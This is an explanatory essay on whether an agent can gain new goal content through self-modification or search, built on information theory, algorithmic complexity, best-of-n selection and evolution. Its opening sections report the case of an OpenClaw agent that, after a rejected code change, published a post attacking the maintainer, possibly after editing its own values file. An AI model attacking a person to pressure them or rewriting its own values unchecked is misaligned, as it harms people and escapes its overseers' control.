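# Can self-modification or search add goal content an agent did not start with?

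## What counts as goal content, and what counts as new

An agent is a system that selects actions according to how well they serve some goal. People are agents by this definition, and so are chess programs and many of the systems that companies now build around language models. Some agents can also change themselves by learning, searching through possible versions of themselves, or rewriting the instructions and code that govern them. The question is whether such an agent can end up with a goal whose content was nowhere in it at the start. This question has no settled name, and the relevant results come from information theory, the theory of computation, machine learning and moral philosophy. People who disagree about a particular case often mean different things by "goal" and by "new".

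A case from February 2026 shows how easily that happens. Willison (2026) described how an AI agent named MJ Rathbun used a GitHub account to propose a small change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, rejected the change, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a framework for operating language models as autonomous agents. At the start of each session, OpenClaw loads SOUL.md, a plain-text file that describes the agent's character and values. Rathbun's copy contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Like OpenClaw's default template, it ended with an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learns who it is.

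The Decoder reported in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* that the person running the agent came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator did not know when those two lines had entered the file. Shambaugh weighed the possibilities in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog. Some lines have human spelling mistakes ("Your a scientific programming God!"), which suggests that the operator wrote them. Others read like machine prose, the operator claimed to have given the agent very little guidance, and the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This evidence is consistent with the file having drifted as the agent edited it. Shambaugh put 75% on the agent having acted on its own, 20% on the operator having directed the attack, and 5% on there being no agent. The 75% covers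 a spectrum of histories for the file, from the operator writing it to the agent changing it through its own edits.

Suppose the agent did write "Champion Free Speech" into its own file. One observer might say that it acquired a goal it didn't have the day before. Another might say that the underlying language model had already learned the rhetoric of free speech from its training text, so the edit brought out something that was already there. The two could agree on all the facts of the episode and still disagree about whether the goal was new.

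### Goals, means and the edge of the agent

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants as a means to something else. "Wants" here refers to the standard by which the agent picks its actions, and doesn't imply that it has feelings. The distinction matters for Rathbun because Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. If that is right, attacking Shambaugh was an instrumental goal, and the final goal may have been the old one of getting code merged. Any planner with a final goal and a picture of the world constantly forms new instrumental goals and drops them when circumstances change, so the interesting question is whether an agent can gain new final goals.

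The usual way to state a final goal precisely is as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Doubling all the numbers doesn't change any of the agent's choices, so an agent that rewrites its utility function in this way still has the same goal.

What counts as new also depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. Rathbun could be the text file alone, or the file together with the language model that reads it. A sentence that the model composes and saves comes from outside the agent under the first definition and from inside it under the second. No theorem settles which definition is correct, but we have to choose one before we can meaningfully count what is new.

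### Counting in bits

Goal content is the information, measured in bits, that singles out an agent's final goal from the alternatives. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives one bit of information when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose there are eight possible goals, labeled 000 to 111. One of them is the target, meaning whatever the agent's goal ought to match, such as the designer's intention, human values, or a moral truth if there is one. The agent starts with only the first digit of the target. If the target is 101, the agent starts with 1, so 100, 101, 110 and 111 remain open to it. It prefers these four goals to the other four and has no preference among them.

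Entropy is the standard measure of how uncertain one is about which possibility holds. It is the average of log₂(1/p) over all the possibilities, weighted by each one's probability p. Eight equally likely goals give log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If one of the eight has probability 1/2 and the other seven share the remainder equally, the entropy is about 2.4 bits, because half the time a single yes-or-no question is enough to identify the goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) treats a person's unknown goal in this way and points out that the probabilities belong to whoever is trying to infer the goal. Goal content is therefore relative to a list of alternatives. If the list is extended to sixteen equally likely goals, the same goal carries four bits, though nothing about the agent has changed.

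Mutual information is the number of bits we learn about one variable by observing another. It equals the entropy of one variable minus the entropy that remains after we learn the other. The target has 3 bits of entropy, and 2 remain after an observer sees the agent's starting digit, so the starting goal carries 1 bit about the target. With a copying error one time in ten, that 1 bit would shrink to about 0.53. *A space of goals* (2021) states that mutual information is never negative and is zero when the two variables are independent, which is the property that matters most in what follows.

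Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) apply this measure to the objectives of AI systems in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider a designer whose true preferences are too complicated to write out and an agent that optimises a proxy, a scoring rule that only approximates those preferences. They measure the proxy's quality by its mutual information with the true preferences, and prove that if the designer conveys those preferences through a message of fixed length, this mutual information cannot exceed the number of bits in the message. Their estimates for a coding agent also suggest that three bits should not be taken as typical. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. This estimate relies on the strong assumption that the designer's verdict on one outcome reveals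 nothing about any other. They argue that relaxing the assumption would not help much, but their formal treatment covers only an idealised form of generalisation.

Entropy and mutual information are averages over a range of possibilities, while algorithmic complexity measures a single object: it is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the object. The Python command `print("01"*500000)` prints a million characters but is only 18 characters long, or 144 bits at eight bits each, so the complexity of that long string is tiny. The record of a million coin tosses can almost never be shortened this way, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Changing the programming language shifts all these figures by some constant, which is negligible for a goal that takes a book to describe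 but makes the measure useless for a goal that is one of eight labels. The small example therefore uses entropy and mutual information.

### Three questions inside the word "new"

Whether an agent's goal is new can be a question about content, target, or access. The content is new if the goal now contains bits that it did not contain at the start. The goal is new with respect to its target if those bits carry more information about what the goal ought to match. Access is new if a reasoner with limited time and computing power can now use content that was only implicit before.

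The earlier agent, which holds the digit 1, tries 0 as its second digit, and a judge who knows the target accepts it. The agent then tosses a coin for the third digit and adopts the result. Its goal now contains 2 bits that it did not start with. Only 1 of them is about the target, since the coin is independent of it. No old, hidden content has become usable, because the agent started with none. The same change therefore counts as 2, 1 or 0 bits, depending on which of these is measured.

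| What happens to the last two digits | New bits of content | New bits about the target | Old bits made usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge settles one, a coin the other | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coins settle both | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The judge settles both | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The agent decodes a scrambled copy that its program held all along | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the bottom row, the agent's program contains the whole target from the start, but two of the digits are encoded and take computation to read. An outside observer with unlimited computing power would see nothing new when the agent finished decoding them, but the agent could now act on a preference that had previously made no difference to its behavior. Ordinary entropy and mutual information do not capture this change, so some researchers have looked for measures that account for computing time, such as epiplexity.

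The row with two coins has a close counterpart in machine learning. Marklund and colleagues consider a neural network that is meant to score outcomes, but whose internal numbers are set at random and never trained on human feedback. The network still assigns a definite score to every outcome. An agent could pursue high scores with great skill, but the objective would contain zero bits of information about what the designer wanted. So a goal can be richly specified, and new on the content question, while being unrelated to its intended target.

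An agent can also have many bits about the target and still not match it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with two possible goals and an interface that usually delivers the intended outcome. If the connections are swapped, so that each goal leads to the other's outcome, the mutual information between goal and outcome stays at 0.9 bits, but the person's chance of success drops from 90% to zero. In the eight-goal case, an agent that always adopts the opposite of the target, such as 010 for 101, has all 3 bits about it and is always wrong. An observer who knew the rule could work out the target from the agent's goal, but the agent would still be pursuing something else. Bits about the target make a reliable match possible, but whether the agent uses them the right way round has to be checked separately.

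### How much of a goal shows in behaviour

All of this assumes that we can inspect the goal, but usually we can only watch what the agent does. One existing measure of how much a goal shapes behaviour is relevant goal information, which *What do You Want to do Today?* (van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv, 2010) describes as the amount of information an agent must maintain about its goal. It is the minimum of I(G; A | W), the mutual information between the goal G and the action A given the state of the world W, across all ways of behaving that reach a chosen level of performance.

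van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, calculated it for a simulated agent moving through a set of rooms on a grid, where the goal could be any cell. Identifying the goal took 9.4 bits. Acting on it as well as possible took only 1.06 bits per step on average. The gap is less strange than it looks. The agent has four moves, north, east, south and west, so no single choice can reflect more than log₂ 4 = 2 bits of anything, and for most of a journey all that matters about a distant goal is which door leads towards it.

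The same holds on a smaller scale for the eight goals. If they are rooms at the ends of a corridor that forks three times, each digit of a goal gives one turn. An agent with a complete goal uses only one of its three bits at each fork. An agent with only the first digit behaves the same way at the first fork but has nothing to guide its later turns.

An agent can suddenly change course without changing its goal. In van Dijk's simulation, the need for fresh goal information peaked around doorways, where the agent had to consult parts of an unchanged goal that had not mattered until then. Different goals can also produce the same behaviour. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, if a hundred goals lead to only two observable behaviours, watching the agent can reveal at most one bit about which goal it has. Telling goals apart requires situations in which they lead to different actions. *Action-Sufficient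 Goal Representations* (2026) uses a closely related quantity and proves one direction of this relationship, that where the probability of an action varies with the goal, the mutual information between the two, conditional on the circumstances, is above zero.

Relevant goal information takes the set of possible goals as given. It can show that a goal is guiding the agent, but not where the goal came from.

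### Where a bit can come from

There are five places to look.

- The starting program, meaning everything inside the agent's boundary before it runs, including any trained network and any files. In the example it supplies the first digit.
- Random numbers, such as the coin tosses. They can fill in any digit and, being independent of the target, carry no bits about it.
- An evaluator, which is anything that scores or accepts candidates during a search: a fitness test, a reward signal, a human judge. One acceptance or rejection can settle one digit.
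- Observations, such as a note the agent finds with the second digit written on it.
- The number of steps run. A program that counts through the four open goals holds a different one after each step, so choosing where it stops amounts to choosing a goal, which is worth 2 bits.

We judge a case by assigning each bit of the agent's final goal to its source. Suppose an agent ends with the goal 101, having started with the first 1, taken the 0 from the evaluator, and got the last 1 from a coin flip. Its goal has three bits of content, but only the first two carry information about the target, so an agent built this way has a probability of one half of ending up with the right goal. This accounting is supported by the data-processing inequality, a theorem that limits what processing alone can add.

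Goal content is not always simple to attribute. If a person watches a program count and halts it when a goal looks good, the stopping time depends on the person's judgement, so the bits come from the person as evaluator. Two sources can also supply content jointly. Suppose a note gives the second digit in code, correct if a certain coin came up heads and reversed if it came up tails. Neither the note nor the coin alone gives any information about the digit, but together they determine it. Any split of that bit between them would be arbitrary, so it makes sense to credit both.

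The record of where Rathbun's goal content came from has gaps that no outsider can now fill. If the operator typed "Champion Free Speech" before the first session, the line belongs to the starting program. If the agent wrote it after reading posts on Moltbook, some of its content may have come from those observations, some from chance in how the model picks its words, and some from the model's training, which counts as part of the start only on the wide reading of the agent's boundary. The operator's occasional replies, such as the advice to act more professionally, served as a limited evaluator. Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond what the agent did on GitHub. A dated history of edits to one text file would have settled much of the uncertainty.

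*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents and, as a precaution, gave none of them permission to write to its own SOUL.md. The paper cites Shambaugh on personality drift as the reason, though Shambaugh offered drift only as one possible history among several. The precaution is still useful to anyone who wants to trace a goal to its source, because it rules out one route by which new content could last from session to session. But each agent also kept a persistent session running between its scheduled activities, and what it read and wrote there could continue to influence what it did next.

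## What an agent can gain by rewriting itself with no outside input

Suppose an agent can rewrite any part of itself but receives no outside input, such as messages, scores or new data, while it does so. It has only its starting state and a supply of random numbers. The data-processing inequality limits how much the agent's goal can come to reflect a target through this process.

Let V be the target. Let G₀ be the whole agent at the start, including its code, its files and any trained network, and let G₁ be the agent after the rewrite. If V can affect G₁ only by way of G₀, then

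I(V; G₁) ≤ I(V; G₀).

The rewritten agent carries at most as many bits about the target as the original did.

### Why the inequality holds

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, derives the inequality from the chain rule. This rule splits the information that two variables jointly carry about a third into what one of them carries and what the other adds. We can split the information that G₀ and G₁ carry about V in either order:

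I(V; G₀, G₁) = I(V; G₀) + I(V; G₁ | G₀)

I(V; G₀, G₁) = I(V; G₁) + I(V; G₀ | G₁)

The vertical bar means "given". So I(V; G₁ | G₀) is what the rewritten agent reveals about the target to someone who already knows everything about the original. If the target affects G₁ only through G₀, that person learns nothing more, and this term is zero. Setting the two right-hand sides equal then gives

I(V; G₁) = I(V; G₀) − I(V; G₀ | G₁).

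The inequality follows because mutual information is never negative. The last term is exactly the information lost in the rewrite, which is what someone who has only the rewritten agent could still learn about the target from the original. *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019) states that the two sides are equal exactly when this term is zero.

The same limit applies however intelligent the agent is and however it chooses its changes, because the proof assumes nothing about either.

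### Checking the condition

The precise condition is that, given G₀, the probability of each possible G₁ does not depend on V. *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* notes that this holds whenever the probabilities of the rewrite's results depend only on its starting state. The rewrite may therefore use chance. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) puts the condition in words, saying that processing does not add information "in the absence of additional information sources".

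To check a real case, list every variable that plays a part and draw an arrow from each one to whatever depends on it directly. The inequality holds if the drawing passes two checks:

- Every route between the target and the rewritten agent passes through the starting agent, whichever way the arrows along it point.
- Nothing that feeds into the rewrite, apart from the starting agent, also fed into the starting agent.

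An agent that fills in its goal with fresh coin tosses passes both tests. Its diagram is V → G₀ → G₁, plus an arrow from the coins to G₁. A judge who knows the target and scores the agent's attempts would add a route from V to G₁ that bypasses the starting agent, G₀. A route can also run against the direction of an arrow, because two things can share a cause. If a designer's upbringing shaped both her intentions and a manual she wrote before she formed them, an agent that reads the manual may learn something about her intentions.

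Whether MJ Rathbun can gain information about human values by editing itself depends on whether we count its language model as part of the agent. If the agent is only the SOUL.md file, the model that edits the file is an outside source of information about human values, because its training text reflects them. An edit could then add some of that information to the file. If the agent includes the model, editing without outside input can move that information from the model into the file, but the agent as a whole gains none.

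Checking what fed into the starting agent can reveal a less obvious way for a process not to be closed. Suppose the agent starts with the first digit of its target and the coded note from earlier, which reveals the second digit only to someone who also knows how a certain coin fell. The starting agent has 1 bit of information about the target. If it later learns how the coin fell, it has 2 bits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the coin helped determine the contents of the note, so the process wasn't closed. In a closed process, the random numbers have to be independent of the target and the starting agent taken together. Coins that the agent tosses after it has started meet this requirement.

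### What coin tosses add

The earlier agent with eight equally likely goals starts with only the first digit of its target. If it tosses a coin for each of the other two digits, it has a complete goal with 3 bits of content. But an observer can still learn only the first digit of the target from this goal, so the goal carries 1 bit about the target, as before. It matches the target only if both coins land the right way, which has probability 1/4.

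Other closed rewrites give different combinations of these three quantities.

| How the agent forms its new goal | Entropy of the new goal (bits) | Bits about the target | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first digit and tosses coins for the rest | 3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Keeps the first digit and sets the rest to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Reverses the first digit and tosses coins for the rest | 3 | 1 | 0 |
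| Tosses coins for all three digits | 3 | 0 | 1/8 |

A rewrite with no outside input can't give the agent more than a 1/4 chance of choosing the target goal, because four goals are equally likely given everything in its starting state. A rewrite can still improve a poor match. An agent that starts with the reversed digit has no chance of being right, but if it happens to flip that digit and tosses coins for the others, its chance rises to 1/4. The flip corrects how the agent uses the bit it already had, without adding any information about the target.

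The row with zeros has the same chance of a match as the row with two coins, but its entropy is only 1 bit. An observer who knows the rule can work out the whole goal from the first digit. In general, a deterministic rewrite cannot raise the entropy of an agent's state, and a random one can raise it by at most one bit per coin toss.

The data-processing inequality therefore limits what a goal is about, but not how much content it has. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that entropy, algorithmic complexity and mutual information do not distinguish meaningful from meaningless information.

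The inequality also applies only if there is a target. Suppose there is no moral truth, and no designer or other person whose wishes the agent ought to match. Then V stands for nothing, and the theorem has no quantity to bound. The agent could still toss a thousand coins and adopt a final goal with a thousand bits of new content. Even if that goal is arbitrary, the theorem gives no reason to deny that it is new. So anyone who uses the data-processing inequality to argue that agents cannot acquire new goals must first say what the target is.

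### Single agents and lucky guesses

The inequality is about averages, and it allows a particular agent to toss two coins and land on exactly the right goal. To deal with single agents we need algorithmic complexity, written K(x) for an object x. If f is a computable rule that turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

This is because we can always print f(x) by combining the shortest program for x, a program for f, and a short instruction to apply f to x. The constant c covers the length of that instruction and depends only on the programming language.

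When an agent rewrites itself, the rule for the rewrite is already part of x. The outside rule f is then "run this agent until it stops", which is the same for every agent. So a deterministic agent that rewrites itself and then stops can add at most a fixed number of bits, however elaborate the rewrite. If an engineer instead supplies a 5,000-bit update script, it could add roughly 5,000 bits to the agent, and those bits would have come from the engineer.

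There is a similar rule for information about a target. The algorithmic mutual information between two objects is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

where K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains it as the number of bits of description that x and y can share. The computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced the laws that govern this quantity. Levin (1974), in *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth)*, gave a new definition of the information that one object carries about another and showed that random and certain other processes do not increase it.

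For a deterministic rule that produces a result, the law is

I(f(x) : y) ≤ I(x : y) + K(f) + c.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that f(x) can carry at most about K(f) bits more information about y than x does. One way to produce y from x is to compute f(x) first and then produce y from that, so producing y from x takes at most about K(f) more bits than producing it from f(x). The information an object carries about y is the number of bits it saves in describing y, so the same limit applies to information. Levin later expressed the idea in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* as "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime".

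Coin flips can add information about a single target by luck, but large gains are very unlikely. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* bounds the probability of gaining d bits by a constant times 2⁻ᵈ. The underlying law is stated in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (Vereshchagin, 2019). If I is the information about the target, the average of 2ᴵ after the random step is at most a constant times 2ᴵ before it. A gain of d bits multiplies 2ᴵ by 2ᵈ, so if such gains were much more common than one in 2ᵈ, the average would exceed this limit. Vereshchagin also proved the corresponding law for infinite sequences, which Levin had stated without proof in 1974. According to Vereshchagin, nobody had published a proof since.

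Suppose the target is a string of 1,000 random digits, each 0 or 1, and the agent starts with the first 400. It guesses the remaining 600 by tossing a coin for each. The chance that the next 20 digits are all correct is about one in a million. About 300 of the 600 will match the target, but coin tosses match any string about half the time, so this much agreement carries no information.

A deterministic program that halts cannot print a string much more complex than itself. A set of dice can do this easily, as Levin (2002) points out in *Forbidden Information*. But dice and programs, alone or combined, have only a negligible chance of producing much information about a specific target string beyond what their starting materials contained.

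### Levin's postulate about physical processes

In *Forbidden Information*, Levin suggests that no physical process, not just rolling dice or running programs, can increase information about a specific sequence. This is a postulate, which he says cannot be proved. He compares it to the principle that we cannot generate power from uniform heat. An agent that reads a note learns something, but the agent and the note together contain no more information than before.

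Levin's argument is inductive. Scientists explain complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones, which they model as deterministic, random or a mixture of the two. None of these increases information about a target. So if a complicated process increased it, some elementary process that cannot be explained by simpler ones would have to increase it too. He accepts that we cannot rule out such a process, but he sees no reason to expect one.

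Levin's precise version, the Independence Postulate, is narrower. Under it, if one sequence has an n-bit mathematical definition and another can be found in the physical world by following k bits of directions, then the two share fewer than k + n + c bits of information, where c is a constant. Levin's example is that all the mathematics ever published contains little information about the complete list of true statements of arithmetic. That list has a short definition, but no program can compute it.

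If there were a moral truth with a short mathematical definition that no program could compute, the Independence Postulate would imply that no agent in the physical world could learn much of it, by reasoning or by observation. Whether any moral truth is like that is an open question. The postulate doesn't prevent an agent from learning about human values or designers' intentions by observing people, because these exist in people's brains and show in their behaviour.

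### How much the number of steps can add

The bound on K(f(x)) applies when the rewriting ends. But an agent might keep rewriting itself indefinitely, and we might inspect it after t steps. If the agent is deterministic, its state then depends only on its starting program and t. We can take f to be "run for t steps", so K(f) is about K(t). After t steps, the agent's complexity and its information about any target have therefore each grown by at most about K(t).

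K(t) grows very slowly. Bédard shows that it is at most

log₂ t + log₂ log₂ t + log₂ log₂ log₂ t

plus smaller terms. The first term is roughly the number of binary digits in t, and the others pay for specifying how long the number is. For a billion steps, the three terms come to about 30, 5 and 2 bits. A round number such as exactly one billion costs less, because it has a short description. A machine that had taken a billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have taken about 4 × 10²⁶ steps, and the first term would still be only 88 bits. A goal that takes a book to describe needs hundreds of thousands of bits even after compression, so running time alone could supply only a tiny part of it.

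This might seem to conflict with the fact that a very short program can list every possible goal. One such program goes through all strings of 0s and 1s in order of length: the empty string, then 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000, and so on. Every goal anyone can write down appears somewhere in this list. So a program a few dozen characters long will at some point hold exactly the right goal, even if that goal takes a million bits to describe.

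The difficulty is knowing when to stop. In Bédard's numbering of the same list, the empty string is number 1 and the string 101 is number 13, which is 1101 in binary. Every string's number, written in binary, is the string itself with an extra 1 in front, so anyone who could tell the program where to stop would already have the goal.

The missing bits are therefore in the choice of stopping point. If the program contains the instruction to stop at 13, the goal was there from the start. If a power cut stops the program at an arbitrary moment, the goal it holds then is no more likely to match the target than one chosen by coin tosses. If a person stops it at a goal they like, that person supplies the bits by acting as an evaluator.

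Vereshchagin describes a stranger case, in which a program appears to exceed the limit. The program starts with a number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. It runs every program of length up to n in parallel and records the output of each one that halts. After the last halting program finishes, the record never changes, and it contains every string of complexity at most n. The record itself has complexity of at least about n, because anyone who had it could find a string that was not on it, and every such string has complexity greater than n. When n is 1,000, the program starts with about 10 bits and produces a record whose complexity is at least about 1,000 bits.

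The program never halts, however, and nothing in its output shows that the record is complete. The number of the step at which the last addition occurs has a complexity of about n, since anyone who knew it could run the program up to that step and obtain the record. So the step count again accounts for the extra bits. An agent whose goal settled in this way could end up with much more goal content than it started with, but no one, including the agent, would have a general method for telling when the goal had settled.

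Epstein (2013), in *Randomness Conservation over Algorithms*, extends the conservation law to programs that may never halt. He shows that the law then needs an extra term, which is the information that the starting string and the target together share with the halting sequence, an infinite record of which programs halt. Epstein calls strings that contain a lot of information about the halting sequence "exotic". If Levin's postulate is correct, we should not expect to find one in the physical world without very long directions.

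All these bounds allow the agent unlimited computing power, so they do not capture gains in access.

### What survives many rewrites

An agent that can rewrite itself once can usually do it again, which gives a chain V → G₀ → G₁ → G₂ and so on. John Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* analyses chains of this kind. It is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line.

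His argument starts from the data-processing inequality, under which information about the original message can never increase from one step to the next. Since that information also cannot fall below zero, it must approach some limit, and near that limit each step can lose very little. In the long run, later steps must therefore preserve the remaining information almost perfectly, and everything else is lost.

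Wentworth also shows that perfect preservation requires some feature of one version to determine a feature of the next version with certainty, and that feature must carry all the remaining information about the original. In the game, the players may garble every word and still preserve the length of the message if each of them repeats the length exactly.

To see how quickly imperfect copying destroys information, suppose the agent that starts with one correct digit has a fixed chance of miscopying it each time it rewrites itself.

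| Chance of an error in each rewrite | Number of rewrites | Bits left about the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.008 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.56 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 |
| None | Any number | 1 |

The agent can have a complete three-digit goal at every stage. The later goals would look as definite as the earlier ones, and the agent could pursue them just as effectively, but they would have almost no connection with the target. Further rewriting without outside input could not restore the connection, because the agent could not tell which digits were wrong.

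Keeping several copies of a goal helps preserve it. Wentworth describes someone who cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, with a small random error in each, then throws the original away and repeats the process with each new piece. The number of strings doubles every round. No single string preserves the original length exactly, but the errors are independent, so the average length changes less and less each round. In the limit, the strings together are as informative as a single noisy copy of the original. A self-modifying agent could protect its goal in a similar way by storing more copies at each rewrite. A fixed number of copies, each exposed to independent errors, would only slow the loss.

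A commenter on Wentworth's essay called the mathematics fairly tautological and pointed out that the proof covers only the case where the information stops falling completely at some step. In practice, the losses might keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. The theorem also gives no timescale. With one error in a thousand, more than half of the original bit survives a hundred rewrites, and the agent may not be in use that long. These limits don't affect the simpler claim that information can never rise along the chain, which follows directly from the data-processing inequality.

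That claim also applies when V is the agent's own original goal. Each later version carries at most as much information about V as the version before it. Someone who has only the latest version of a self-edited file such as Rathbun's may be unable to work out what the first version contained, however carefully they study it.

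## What random variation and search can add

An agent that rewrites itself with no outside input can keep or lose information about its target, but it cannot gain any. Search can add such information. In a search, a generator produces candidates, for instance by tossing coins or randomly changing the best candidate so far, and an evaluator judges them. The agent then adopts a candidate that does well.

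The chain rule separates what the two parts contribute. Let C be the candidates and E the evaluator's verdicts on them. As before, V is the target, G₀ the agent at the start and G₁ the agent afterwards. The agent has only G₀, C and E to work from, so

I(V; G₁) ≤ I(V; G₀) + I(V; C | G₀) + I(V; E | G₀, C).

The middle term is zero if the generator uses only the agent's starting state and fresh random numbers. Only the verdicts can then raise the agent's information about the target. When later candidates depend on earlier verdicts, the same split applies to each round.

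The last term cannot exceed the entropy of the verdicts, so a search that receives k yes-or-no answers gains at most k bits of information about the target. This limit does not apply to the amount of new content the search can add. If the evaluator accepts a goal made from a thousand coin tosses, the agent gains a thousand bits of new content, but the verdict provides at most one bit of information, on average, about what the goal ought to be.

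### Questions about the four open goals

In the running example, the agent's first digit leaves four equally likely goals open: 100, 101, 110 and 111. Suppose a judge knows that the target is 101 and answers truthfully. If the agent names one of the four goals and asks whether it is the target, the chance of a yes is 1/4, so the answer is worth

¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.81 bits

on average. If the agent asks instead whether the second digit is 0, the two answers are equally likely and it gains 1 bit. A similar question about the third digit gives another bit and settles the goal.

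Naming goals one at a time also identifies the right one, but it takes 2.25 questions on average. A good generator therefore makes a search faster by proposing candidates that split the remaining possibilities evenly, but it cannot extract more information than the judge has. If the judge had only the second digit, the search would get just 1 bit from it, even after a million questions.

What a verdict is worth depends on how it relates to the target:

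| What answers "Is the second digit 0?" | Bits gained about the target |
|---|---|
| A judge who knows the target | 1 |
| A judge who knows the target but answers wrongly one time in ten | 0.53 |
| A coin toss | 0 |
| A rule in the agent's own program that favours 1s | 0 |

The bottom row is the easiest to misread in practice, because the chance of a match is still 1/4 even when the agent appears to select its goal carefully. An agent with such a rule could list all four open goals, score each one and adopt 111 as the winner, which would complete its goal. But it would compute every score from its own starting state, so the data-processing inequality still applies. The same is true of an agent that scores candidate goals with its own trained network.

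### Choosing the best of n

Companies that build language models often use a simple search called best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a second network called a reward model scores them, and the search returns the answer with the highest score. Two formulas measure how much this selection can add, and they give different numbers.

Once the n candidates are known, identifying the evaluator's choice takes at most log₂ n bits, or 4 bits when n is 16. *How much does your data exploration overfit* (2015) studies a closely related quantity in statistics, where an analyst computes many estimates and reports one. This quantity is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the values of all the estimates, and it is zero if the analyst chooses without looking at them. The paper addresses the bias that arises in the reported result when the choice responds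 to noise in the data. Similarly, if the evaluator is noisy, some of the 4 bits may be about the noise in its scores.

The other formula measures how far selection shifts the distribution of answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over the answers that win, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made each one. To calculate it, describe each possible answer by the share u of answers that score below it. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the highest of them has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) under this density is

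ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this comes to 1.84 in natural-logarithm units, or about 2.65 bits.

Both numbers are ceilings, on different things. Someone who has the whole list of sixteen candidates and the verdict can gain up to 4 bits about the target. An agent that keeps the winner and discards the rest gains at most 2.65 bits, because it no longer knows which candidates lost. (This assumes that the generator has no information about the target beyond what the agent started with.)

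Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the divergence formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which is a shift of 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases. The formula is nearly exact when the generator is very unlikely to produce the same output twice among its n samples, as with long passages of text. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the formula as a bound.

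The running example is more like the counterexample than like long text. Suppose the agent generates sixteen complete goals by tossing coins for the last two digits, and the judge gives full marks only to the target. At least one of the sixteen is the target 99% of the time. The winner carries about 1.90 new bits about the target, which is less than either ceiling because only 2 bits were left to learn.

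### When the evaluator is wrong at the top

Selection favours whatever scores highest, so errors among the highest scores matter most. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) represents a reward model by two score distributions, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. If the two distributions are identical, the top-scoring answer is no more likely to be correct than one chosen at random, however many candidates there are. If they differ, their upper ends matter more as the number of candidates grows.

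Suppose a judge ranks candidate goals sensibly except for one kind of bad candidate, which makes up 1% of the generator's output and always gets the highest score. A single draw is bad 1% of the time. With sixteen draws, a bad candidate wins about 15% of the time, and with five hundred it wins more than 99% of the time. The extra searching gives the final goal a higher score but makes it fit the target less well. A judge whose scores are quite informative about the target can therefore still lead a thorough search to the wrong goal.

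### How natural selection produced drives

Biological evolution is the clearest case of a search that produced new goals. Many animals fear predators, enjoy company or care for their young, but the first living things, from which they descend, were single cells that did none of this. Mutation and sexual recombination generated the variants, and differences in survival and reproduction served as the evaluator.

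These drives are new to the lineage, since no early ancestor had them, but they are largely part of an individual animal's starting program, since it inherits the genes that build them. The drives carry information about which behaviours led to descendants in past environments, but descendants are not usually what the animals want. People seek sweet food and sex for their own sake, and many continue to do so when the food harms them or when they use contraception. The evaluator can therefore shape a final goal that differs from the standard it applies.

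The biologist Motoo Kimura argued in 1961 that selection can add at most about 1 bit of information per generation. Robert Worden reached a similar limit in 1995, which *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022) restates and defends. Worden measures the information that shows in a species' bodies and behaviour. If half of a population has blue eyes and half brown, and its descendants all have blue eyes, the species has gained 1 bit. He puts the long-run maximum for the whole species at about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the average number of offspring per pair of parents. If each pair has 16 offspring and 2 survive to replace their parents, one in eight survives, and the maximum is 3 bits per generation.

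In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) used this limit to estimate how much useful information a mammal's genome could hold. He assumed that selection in mammals supplies roughly 1 bit per generation and that copying errors occur about once per hundred million DNA bases. He then argued that each harmful mutation takes one death to remove, however mild its effect, because a milder mutation spreads to more animals before it kills one. He concluded that selection could maintain only about a hundred million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits per base.

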